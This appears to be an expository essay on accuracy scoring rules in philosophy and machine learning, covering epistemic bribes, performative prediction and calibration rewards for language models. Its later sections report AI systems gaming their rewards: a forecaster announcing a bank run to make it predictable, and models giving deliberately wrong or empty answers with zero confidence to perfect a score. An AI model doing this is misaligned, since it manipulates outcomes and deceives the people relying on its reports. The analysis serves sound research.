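Levinstein argues that a proposition's importance often depends on what the world is like, and that fixed weights can't represent this. In the simplest case, a proposition matters more if it is true than if it is false. For example, an accurate opinion about whether there are exactly eight planets might matter more if there are eight than if there are 10,000.

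Suppose that an error counts three times as much when the proposition is true. If someone's probability for it is p, the expected penalty for a credence of x is

3p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

This is lowest when 3p(1 − x) = (1 − p)x, which gives

x = 3p/(1 + 2p).

A person with a probability of 0.5 therefore expects to do best with a credence of 0.75, which reduces her expected penalty from 0.5 to 0.375 even though she has learned nothing about the planets. The best credence is the same if we use the log score, or any other strictly proper score, because tripling the penalty when the proposition is true changes the best credence just as tripling the odds of the proposition would.

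| Probability | Credence with the best expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 |

Under this rule, she could also approach certainty without any evidence, by repeating the calculation. If she adopts 0.75 and recalculates, she expects to do best with 0.9. If she then adopts 0.9, she expects to do best with about 0.96.

Levinstein concedes that epistemic utility theory can handle some cases of this kind with asymmetric rules, which Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers build by weighting thresholds. For example, weighting each threshold q by 4(1 − q)² gives a strictly proper rule under which a credence of x receives a penalty of (1 − x)⁴ if the proposition is true and 2x² − 8x³/3 + x⁴ if it is false. The penalty is 1 for a credence of 0 in a truth and 1/3 for a credence of 1 in a falsehood, so complete errors have the desired ratio.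 But the penalty for a credence of 0.5 is about 0.06 if the proposition is true and 0.23 if it is false, so the falsehood now receives the larger penalty. No smooth strictly proper rule could keep the ratio at three to one for errors of every size, because at a credence of 0.5 a small increase must lower the penalty for a truth by as much as it raises the penalty for a falsehood.

The more serious problem arises when the importance of one proposition depends on the truth of another. Lyndon Johnson narrowly won his second campaign for the US Senate and later became president. Levinstein thinks this makes the details of Johnson's early life worth knowing, and that they wouldn't have been if Johnson had lost. Similarly, someone who wants to understand humanity's most urgent problem should care most about crop yields if that problem is famine, and about the carbon cycle if it is global warming.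 Levinstein treats importance as objective in the Johnson case and as dependent on the person's interests in the second, but his objection applies to both. A defender of separation therefore can't answer it just by denying that importance comes from preferences.

To see the difficulty, suppose two people don't know whether Johnson won. Both have a credence of 0.5 that he did, and a credence of 0.5 that he was an unusually persuasive student. An error about his persuasiveness counts three times as much if he won. The first person thinks the two questions are unrelated. The second thinks there is a 40% chance that he was persuasive and won, a 40% chance that he was neither persuasive nor successful, and a 10% chance of each other combination. The first expects to do best with a credence of 0.5 that he was persuasive. The second expects to do best with

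(3 × 0.4 + 0.1)/(3 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.65.

They have the same credence in the same proposition, so no new formula for turning that credence into a basic penalty can correct for both. Levinstein generalises this into a theorem about measures that add up a smooth penalty for each credence and always give a better score to credences closer to the truth. Such a measure is not proper if the weight of some proposition differs between two situations in which it has the same truth value.

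### Ways out

Levinstein considers what a defender of epistemic utility theory might give up. The defender can't give up the requirement that credences closer to the truth score better, since the theory rests on the idea that accuracy is what matters. If she gives up propriety, she loses the accuracy argument for probabilism. She could deny that importance varies with the facts, but Levinstein finds this implausible. Facts about how bosons and fermions interact are worth knowing because such particles exist.

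The remaining option is to stop adding up separate penalties. Levinstein notes that this would be a major departure from the usual measures. Nobody, he adds, had shown that a non-additive measure could both let importance vary and support the theory's main results. He also doubts that there is a good reason to take this option. If someone is certain that Johnson was born in Texas, her certainty seems to count for more in a world where Johnson became president, whatever else she believes.

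A defender might instead say that the score measures only accuracy, and importance is a separate matter. Levinstein's discussion of dominance contains a reply. A job that pays less than another may still be worth taking, because people also care about leisure and status. Likewise, if accuracy scores leave out something of epistemic value, a person might reasonably accept a worse score to get more of it. He tentatively concludes that the theory can't capture all of epistemic value.

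Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, replies that a measure can have all the properties Levinstein wants and still let importance vary. Levinstein adds varying weights to a strictly proper rule, and the result is no longer strictly proper, whereas Janda chooses a rule that isn't strictly proper but becomes so when the weights are added. On this account, Levinstein's theorem is correct but doesn't cover every way of building a weighted score.

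The example of the two people still limits such a repair. Suppose the penalty for a credence about Johnson's persuasiveness depends only on that credence, whether he was persuasive and whether he won. For both people to expect 0.5 to do best, however they think the two facts are related, changing the credence must change the penalty by the same amount whether or not he won. Winning could add a fixed amount to the penalty, but it couldn't make accuracy about his persuasiveness matter more. For winning to do that, the total score must also depend on other credences.

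One simple way is to give a fixed weight to a conjunction. Let "Johnson was born in Texas" have a weight of 1, and "Johnson was born in Texas and won" a weight of 2. Because these weights don't vary, the measure is still additive and strictly proper. For people who know whether he won, being certain that he was born in Texas scores better than being certain that he wasn't, by 3 points if he won and 1 point if he lost. For people with a credence of 0.5 that he won, the advantage is 2.5 points if he won and 0.5 if he lost.

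Levinstein would presumably object that the value of a belief about Johnson's birthplace now depends on what else the person believes. This is a drawback, but a fairly small one, since it seems reasonable that a fact about Johnson's early life should be worth more to someone who knows why he matters. The example shows that epistemic utility theory can let importance depend on the facts to some extent, though not in the way Levinstein thinks most natural.

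### How propositions are counted

Weighting all propositions equally, instead of by importance, still favours some subjects over others, because a subject's share of the total depends on how many propositions it contains. A million grains of sand form about 500 billion pairs, and there is a truth about the distance between the grains in each pair. If we added a thousand laws of physics to these truths and weighted everything equally, the laws would make up about two billionths of the total.

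Changing the list can also change who is more accurate overall. Scoring the negation of the claim about metals put Bill ahead of Alison, and dividing that claim into three parts would do the same if Bill and Alison each had the same credence in every part as in the original claim.

There is little reason to think that analysing a truth ends in simple truths, which is a problem for the natural solution of breaking every truth down into its simplest parts and counting those. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor traces this solution to philosophers such as Bertrand Russell, who imagined a logically perfect language with one word for each simple object. To say that someone is a bachelor, for example, is to say that he is adult, male and unmarried, but each of these can be analysed further. A tourist pamphlet that describes a castle as made of sandstone doesn't thereby contain everything there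 is to know about sandstone.

Treanor argues that counting truths would not measure the amount of truth even if simple truths existed. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains more truth than a pamphlet about one Scottish castle, so the pamphlet leaves out more truth. But if there are infinitely many truths, both works leave out infinitely many, and presumably the same infinite number. Counting the omitted truths would therefore miss the difference in how much truth each work leaves out.

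Averaging the scores within each subject before combining them would stop a subject from gaining weight when someone splits it into more questions. But someone would still have to decide whether geology is one subject or several, and whether it should count as much as history. Anyone who chooses which questions to score, including a developer preparing questions to train a language model, makes such decisions even if she never assigns a weight.

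## Beliefs and predictions that affect what they are about

When a person's overall accuracy is the sum of her scores on individual propositions, gains on some can make up for a loss on another. This is harmless when her beliefs don't affect the facts, because misjudging one question then doesn't make her more accurate about the rest. But some beliefs do affect the facts, and a person might then become more accurate overall by believing something plainly false.

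### A bribe for denying the obvious

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described such a case in 2013, and Konek and Levinstein discuss it in detail in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play in a minute.

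If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence about each is then 0.5, which costs her 0.25 on the Brier score whatever the child does. Her total penalty is 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, x is 0 and all ten will certainly come out. She can be certain of this, so her total penalty is 1 + 0 = 1. For credences in between, if she matches her other credences to the chances, her expected total is

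(1 − x)² + 10(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 3x²/2,

which rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 as x goes from 0 to 1.

Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. With n children in the summerhouse, Emily's penalty is n/4 if she believes her eyes and 1 if she denies that the visible child is there, so denial does better when n is more than four. With ten children, giving the visible child an importance weight above 2.5 would remove the temptation, but adding more children would bring it back. On the log score, complete denial has an infinite penalty, but Emily would still do best with a credence of about 0.06 in the visible child. Her expected total penalty would be about 4.2, against 6.9 for believing her eyes. Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a similar case for any measure of accuracy.

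Few people would call Emily rational if she took the bribe. As Konek and Levinstein read her, Greaves concludes that a theory that treats accuracy as the fundamental epistemic good can't capture our ordinary idea of epistemic rationality.

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* summarises a simpler example from Selim Berker. A patient will recover from an illness if she believes that she will, but her evidence is that 80% of people with the illness don't recover. Her belief would be true if she held it, yet she doesn't seem to be epistemically required to hold it. Berker is arguing against the view that beliefs are justified by their tendency to promote true belief, which includes some theories that don't use credences.

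### Carr's dilemma

Carr's main example involves only one proposition. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do it. If she adopts a credence of x, her expected Brier score is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. A student who cared only about accuracy would therefore make herself certain that she will do it or certain that she won't, and it wouldn't matter which.

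Carr thinks that a credence of 0.5 is permissible. The student might have good evidence, from experience or even a brain scan, that she stays uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information favours neither success nor failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

The usual calculation of expected scores does permit 0.5, because it leaves out how adopting a different credence would change her chance of success. If she starts at 0.5, a credence of 1 has an expected Brier score of 0.5, and her own has 0.25. But she knows that if she adopted a credence of 1, her score would be zero. Carr argues that an expected score of 0.5 therefore can't be the expected inaccuracy of her having a credence of 1, since a quantity's expected value should equal its actual value for someone who knows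 the actual value.

Carr therefore presents epistemic utility theorists with a dilemma. They can use consequentialist rules, which assess a credence by how accurate a person would be if she adopted it. These rules fit the idea that belief aims at accuracy, but they conflict with conditionalization and even with probabilism. Or they can use nonconsequentialist rules, which leave out the effects of adopting a credence. These support both norms, but they sometimes permit credences that a person knows to be less accurate than others she could have. In those cases, the aim of being accurate doesn't explain why she should follow the rules.

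A case that Carr adapts from the philosopher Michael Caie shows how the conflict affects Joyce's argument for probabilism. The student will now do a handstand if and only if her credence in success is 0.5 or less. Her most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. She will then succeed, and her total Brier score will be 0.25. These credences don't add up to 1, so some probabilistic alternative must dominate them. For example, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 score better if she succeeds (0.125 against 0.25) and if she fails (1.125 against 1.25). But if she adopted them, she would fail and score 1.125.

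The accuracy argument for probabilism thus compares credences while holding the outcome fixed. Pérez Carballo (2022), in *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory*, acknowledges that people who want to account for the outcome's dependence on the credence will reject the usual dominance principle. Carr says that Greaves and Caie want to account for it, as long as rationality requires aiming at truth. Carr herself gives up that requirement and keeps the nonconsequentialist rules, though she thinks they still need a justification. Carr (2019) suggests that a fully nonconsequentialist theory could even let a rational person be modest about her own credences.

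*Counterfactualism Handout* gives two arguments for a norm that critics say permits epistemic bribes. It also replies to that criticism.

### States and acts

Konek and Levinstein think these cases lead us to confuse how well a credal state (a set of credences) fits the world with how much accuracy adopting it would produce. They explain the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Actions are good when they make the world fit our desires, while beliefs are good when they fit the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

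Konek and Levinstein therefore treat adopting a belief in order to become more accurate as a practical matter, even for someone who cares only about accuracy. She might also become more accurate by building the Large Hadron Collider or reading her sister's diary, but she isn't epistemically irrational if she does neither. On this view, the separation claim also means that acting on a preference, even a preference for accuracy, is different from assessing how well a belief fits the facts.

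Suppose Emily takes the bribe. Konek and Levinstein say that she should now regard her own state as less accurate than certainty that all eleven children are or will be outside. Given how things stand, that certainty would have a penalty of 0 instead of 1. If she switched to it, the ten would each have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected penalty would be 5. But this affects only the value of switching. She is epistemically irrational because she should think another state more accurate than the one she is in.

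This verdict doesn't follow from Emily's own credences. Once she is certain there is no child in front of her, she expects a penalty of zero, and strict propriety ensures that she expects no other state to do better. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle, Deference to Chance, on which her estimate of a state's inaccuracy should follow the chances she knows about, even if her credences don't. They admit the principle isn't fully general, because someone could offer her a bribe for misjudging the chances themselves. It is plausible where it applies, but it implies that Emily is wrong because she ignores her evidence, and explaining why that is wrong was a large part of what accuracy was supposed to do.

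Konek and Levinstein's account permits any credence in a case like the handstand, since whatever credence the student adopts will match her chance of success. This answers Carr's objection to Joyce's earlier proposal for separating acts from states. Carr pointed out that nothing is wrong with the state of being certain of success, so one could only criticize how the student became certain, which the theory had also recommended. Konek and Levinstein can reply that the recommendation was practical, and that epistemic rationality never required her to become certain.

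Other cases leave no rational option. Suppose Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence in getting a promotion is below 0.5, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she should think a different one more accurate. Konek and Levinstein accept that she has no rational option and attribute this to the way the world is set up. They compare her situation to a pair of buttons wired so that whichever one a person prefers pays less.

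So their answer accepts the second option in Carr's dilemma and tries to supply the missing justification. Carr objects that it makes no sense to ask how valuable a credence is in a situation where nobody has it. This objection seems too strong. A map can fit a coastline even if nobody uses it, and we can compare the fit of unused maps without asking what would happen if a captain adopted one.

It is harder to explain why someone who wants accuracy should follow rules that sometimes leave her with less of it. Konek and Levinstein compare her to a man choosing a birthday present for his partner. A good present fits the desires his partner already has. If he bought socks and slipped his partner a pill that creates a desire for socks, the present would reliably match the desire, but only because he had changed the desire to fit the present. Similarly, they say, epistemic norms are a means of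 securing accuracy in the right way, by fitting beliefs to the world.

This is a reasonable account of what belief is for, but accepting it means conceding much of what Carr wanted. Whether a person is rational now depends on how she became accurate as well as on how accurate she ends up. A veritist can still say that accuracy is the only thing that makes a credal state good, but not that rational people always do what they expect to make them most accurate.

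### Predictions that change the outcome

A developer who rewards an AI system for accurate forecasts is in a different position from someone assessing Emily's beliefs, because the reward goes up whether the forecast was adjusted to fit the outcome or the outcome changed to fit the forecast. Most work on scoring rules avoids this problem by assuming that forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

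Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative, a term that machine-learning researchers took up after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study an expert, human or artificial, who knows how each possible report would affect the probability of the event and chooses the report with the best expected score. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability the expert assigns to the event after making it.

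In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability of p, the probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The next table shows the expected Brier score for these and two other reports.

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
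|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best expected score by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one about 95% likely. It could instead have honestly announced a 10% chance, and that would have been accurate too. The Brier score includes no preference for bank runs, but it rewards causing one here because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

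### What a scoring rule can guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any report that isn't at the edge of the range, there is a possible world in which it is the only fixed point but the expert scores better by reporting something else. This is true even if the outcome always shifts by less than the report does. They also prove that if the relationship between reports and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside reports at the edge.

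Suppose an AI forecasts whether a toy will sell out. If it forecasts 0.7, the probability is 0.7, so that forecast is honest. But each increase of 0.1 in the forecast raises the probability by 0.02 because more parents rush to the shops. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is about 0.767, which raises the probability to about 0.713 and lowers the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.207. Exaggerating slightly improves the expected score because the added penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the reduction from making the outcome more predictable grows roughly in proportion to it.

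The size of the exaggeration depends on m, the rule's threshold weighting. Suppose a report of x is the best one and isn't 0 or 1. For a smooth rule and a single proposition, x then exceeds the resulting probability by

influence × (penalty if false − penalty if true)/m(x),

where influence is the rate at which the probability rises with the report. For the toy, this is 0.2 × 0.533/2, or about 0.053. The formula also shows that a constant which was previously harmless now matters. Adding a fixed penalty whenever the toy doesn't sell out would leave the rule strictly proper and its threshold weighting unchanged. An expert who couldn't affect sales would have no reason to change her forecast, but one who could would have more reason to exaggerate.

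Oesterheld and colleagues show that when there are only two possible outcomes, a developer who knows a limit on the expert's influence can make the error as small as she likes. Their rules use a weighting that grows exponentially with the threshold. If the influence is 0.2 and the error must stay within 0.01, the weighting can be proportional to e^(20q), where q is the threshold. Thresholds near 0.75 then have about 22,000 times as much weight as those near 0.25. A system trained with this rule might forecast very badly at low probabilities, where mistakes would barely affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with the same kind of guarantee must have stakes that vary exponentially. A developer would therefore be choosing a very lopsided threshold weighting to get honest forecasts, regardless of the decisions they were meant to inform.

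Even this doesn't make the expert indifferent about what happens. If there are several fixed points, she will still favour the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every relationship with a given amount of influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear relationships between reports and probabilities for five outcomes, and 948 runs finished within the time limit. The average straight-line distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. Sizeable errors therefore seem common when reports strongly influence the probabilities, but random linear relationships may not resemble the effects of real forecasts.

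*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents an earlier model in which strictly proper rules also fail to deter experts from manipulating the outcome. Chan adds audits to the model and describes a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

### Removing the incentive

A developer could change how the system uses the scoring rule instead of looking for a better one. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that choose the best report while holding the probabilities fixed, then update the probabilities to reflect that report and choose again. In the bank example, a first report of 0.5 makes the probability of a run 0.476, which becomes the next report, and the reports approach 0.1. If the first report is 0.7, they approach 0.9. Either way, the system ends up honest without having selected an outcome for its predictability, but the first report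 determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

This closely resembles how Konek and Levinstein assess credal states. Both approaches compare possible credences against a world that stays fixed, and both favour credences that match the chances they produce. They also correspond in the cases where no option is rational. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on a theorem that a fixed point always exists if the probability changes continuously with the report. Alice's chance of promotion jumps from 1 to 0 as her credence reaches 0.5, so she has no fixed point.

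Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several learning procedures lead to fixed points or close to them. In a prediction market, for example, the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point if no trader has much weight. These proofs don't show that a large neural network trained to forecast would meet the conditions, or that it would never learn to choose its answers for their effects.

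Others have proposed asking an AI system about a situation in which nobody reads its answer, so that the answer can't affect the outcome. This removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome, but the answer may be wrong about what happens once people do read it. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes no forecast. The system can correctly answer 30%, but publishing that figure would lower the chance to about 25%.

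In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit uncertainty in both. The system is meant to report what its theories make probable without considering how a report might improve its score, but the theorems about scoring rules don't establish that training would achieve this. Even if it did, the question about the bank could have two honest answers, one near 10% and the other near 90%. Choosing between them can't be done on accuracy alone and requires a view about whether a bank run would be bad.

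## Accuracy scores as training objectives for language models

Developers score language models for accuracy at two stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the score depends on the probabilities it gives to the possible continuations. In later training, the model answers questions, and the score depends on whether the answer is correct and sometimes also on a stated confidence such as "70%". Because the model now also chooses the answer that its confidence refers to, a predictably wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt, much as a predictable bank run improved the newspaper AI's score.

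### The log score in pretraining

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position in a training text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Engineers call the average of these penalties the cross-entropy loss, which is the log score applied to tokens. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.2, its penalties are about 0.69 and 1.61. They add up to about 2.30, or −ln 0.1, which is the log score for the two tokens together. In the same way, the penalties for all the tokens in a text add up to the log score for the whole text.

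Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. The Brier score adds up squared errors over all possible outcomes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for a whole text this way. The log score's dominance in pretraining therefore owes a lot to convenience. Its dominance doesn't show that developers care especially about decisions with extreme thresholds, even though the log score weights those decisions heavily.

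Shao and colleagues avoid the obstacle by applying the Brier score or the spherical score to each token separately. They used this method to train translation and summarisation models and to fine-tune two larger models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. They report that the generated text improved substantially without changes to any other settings. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies squared scoring to models that produce text through continuous vectors.

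All these rules give the best expected score to the same probabilities, but they penalise departures from them by very different amounts. In an example from Shao and colleagues, there are 100 possible tokens, and the developer guards against overconfidence by wanting the model to give 0.901 to the right token and 0.001 to each of the others. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 instead, its expected log penalty is infinite, but its expected Brier score gets worse by only about 0.01 and its expected spherical score by less than 0.0001. Training on the spherical score therefore does almost nothing to prevent this overconfidence.

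### Probabilities of text and credences in claims

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that pretraining fits the model to the distribution of human text. The best next-token probabilities match how often people write each continuation, which may differ from how likely a claim is to be true. If most people who write "we only use ten percent of our" go on to write "brains", the model should give "brains" a high probability even though the claim is false. People can also phrase an answer in many ways, so a model might divide a probability of 0.9 among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", leaving each phrase with less than 0.9.

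The difference remains even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the example of birthdays. Suppose a model has learned that people answer birthday questions with a date, but has no information about a particular person's birthday. The best forecast of the text gives each date a probability of about 1/365, which represents the uncertainty accurately. But if the model answers by drawing a date at random from these probabilities, it will state the date as if it were known and will almost always be wrong.

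Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate (produce a plausible falsehood) on at least 20% of birthday questions. They also explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities of text. If a model gives a group of texts a total probability of 0.7 when they make up 60% of the data, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the cross-entropy loss.

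In a multiple-choice test, where the only possible replies are the letters A to D, a token's probability is closest to a credence. A chart from OpenAI that Kalai and colleagues reproduce shows that GPT-4's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

A language model's stated confidence is also text it generates, so "90%" may only be what people tend to write after such an answer, unless something ties the number to how often the answers are correct. Calibration alone wouldn't make the number a credence. One would also expect the model's confidence in incompatible answers to add up to no more than 1, and its confidence in a claim to stay the same when irrelevant details of the question change.

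### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of response that earned higher rewards more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, an answer with a probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", which gets 0, so the reward always favours guessing. Because errors carry no penalty, the threshold for belief described earlier is zero. Kalai and colleagues note that searching the web doesn't change this, because the reward still favours guessing whenever the search fails. They examined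 ten popular tests of language models and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Training models to do well on such tests therefore encourages them to guess.

A reward of this kind is the same whether a model exaggerates its confidence or reports it honestly, so it doesn't correct a model that always claims to be certain.

### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

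Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness and call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward for correctness is p, and the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected total is

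p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its average score by stating a confidence of p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. When confidence is stated honestly, an answer with a 0.8 probability of being correct earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 0.5 probability earns 0.25.

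The training objective needs the reward for correctness as well as the Brier penalty. Under the penalty alone, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of −p(1 − p) if the model reports its confidence honestly. This score is highest when p is 0 or 1, so a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Emily had a similar option in the garden, where she could make the other children easier to predict by misjudging one child.

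A reward of 1 for correctness is just large enough to remove the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer. If the reward were 0.5, an honest answer with probability p of being correct would have an expected score of p² − p/2, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score higher, at 0.

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log penalty brings the problem back. An honest answer now expects

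p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Probability that the answer is correct | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus log penalty | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the log penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, scores higher than any honest answer whose probability of being correct is between 0 and about 0.65. An honest answer with a probability of 0.1 also scores higher than one with a probability of 0.3. Both penalties are strictly proper, so the best confidence to state for a given answer is the same under each, but the answer that scores best can differ.

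Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness solves the problem if there is a limit to how much more a rule penalises a correct answer than a wrong one at the same stated confidence q. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. With the log score, raising the reward for correctness from 1 to 5 would lower the figure of 0.65 to about 0.02, but no finite reward would bring it to zero.

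The reward for correctness is a fixed amount, like the penalty for unsold toys in the earlier forecasting example. As with that penalty, it matters because the model can influence whether its answer is correct.

### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, including both, one or neither of the relevant ones, so that it would often lack the information it needed. The model generated 32 responses to each question, and training reinforced those with a higher reward than the average of the 32.

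They compared accuracy and expected calibration error. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's mean confidence and its proportion of correct answers, weighting by group size. They also tested the models on six datasets not used for training, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and science.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
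|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence close to 100% almost every time, so its calibration error on HotpotQA, 0.37, equals the proportion of questions it got wrong. But it was not trained to state a confidence, and the researchers obtained one by adding a prompt after each answer. The second model is a fairer comparison, since its only task was to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. The model trained with the calibration reward did only slightly better than this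 second model on HotpotQA, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.22. On the other datasets, the scores were 0.21 and 0.27.

The calibration error of 0.03 also makes the stated confidence look more informative than it was. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model's Brier score of 0.21 is only modestly better, so its confidence gave some, but not very strong, indication of which answers were correct.

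Damani and colleagues also asked the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without this step, the calibration error of the model trained with the Brier penalty rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the step to the model trained only for correctness reduced its calibration error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The results varied with the subject and the model. When models were trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, their accuracy on similar problems was 72.7% with the Brier penalty and 72.9% without it, but their calibration error was 0.10 with the penalty instead of 0.26. On unrelated subjects, accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower with the penalty, and the calibration error was still 0.25. On HotpotQA, calibration improved almost as much for OLMo-2-7B as it had for Qwen2.5-7B, with the error falling from 0.38 to 0.09. For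 the newer Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

The theory predicted the failure in the last row of the table. In that run, the researchers took the model already trained for correctness and rewarded it only for a good Brier score. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the response about confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

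Damani and colleagues built a small prediction task to test the log penalty's incentives. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and report a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the log penalty, it answered "−1" on nearly every task, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect.

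The same log reward didn't cause a collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The instructions may also matter, since the prediction task explicitly offered the useless answer, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover that failing deliberately would increase its reward. During training, a model may never find a strategy that the reward favours, but a developer can't rely on this as models or training methods improve.

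Finally, the researchers checked whether the model's confidence in incompatible answers added up to at most 1. For the model trained with the Brier penalty, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On other datasets they were often higher, though not as high as for the model trained only for correctness. Credences that add up to more than 1 would be incoherent, like 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The reward scores one answer at a time, without regard to the confidence the model states in rival answers.

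### Stating a confidence target

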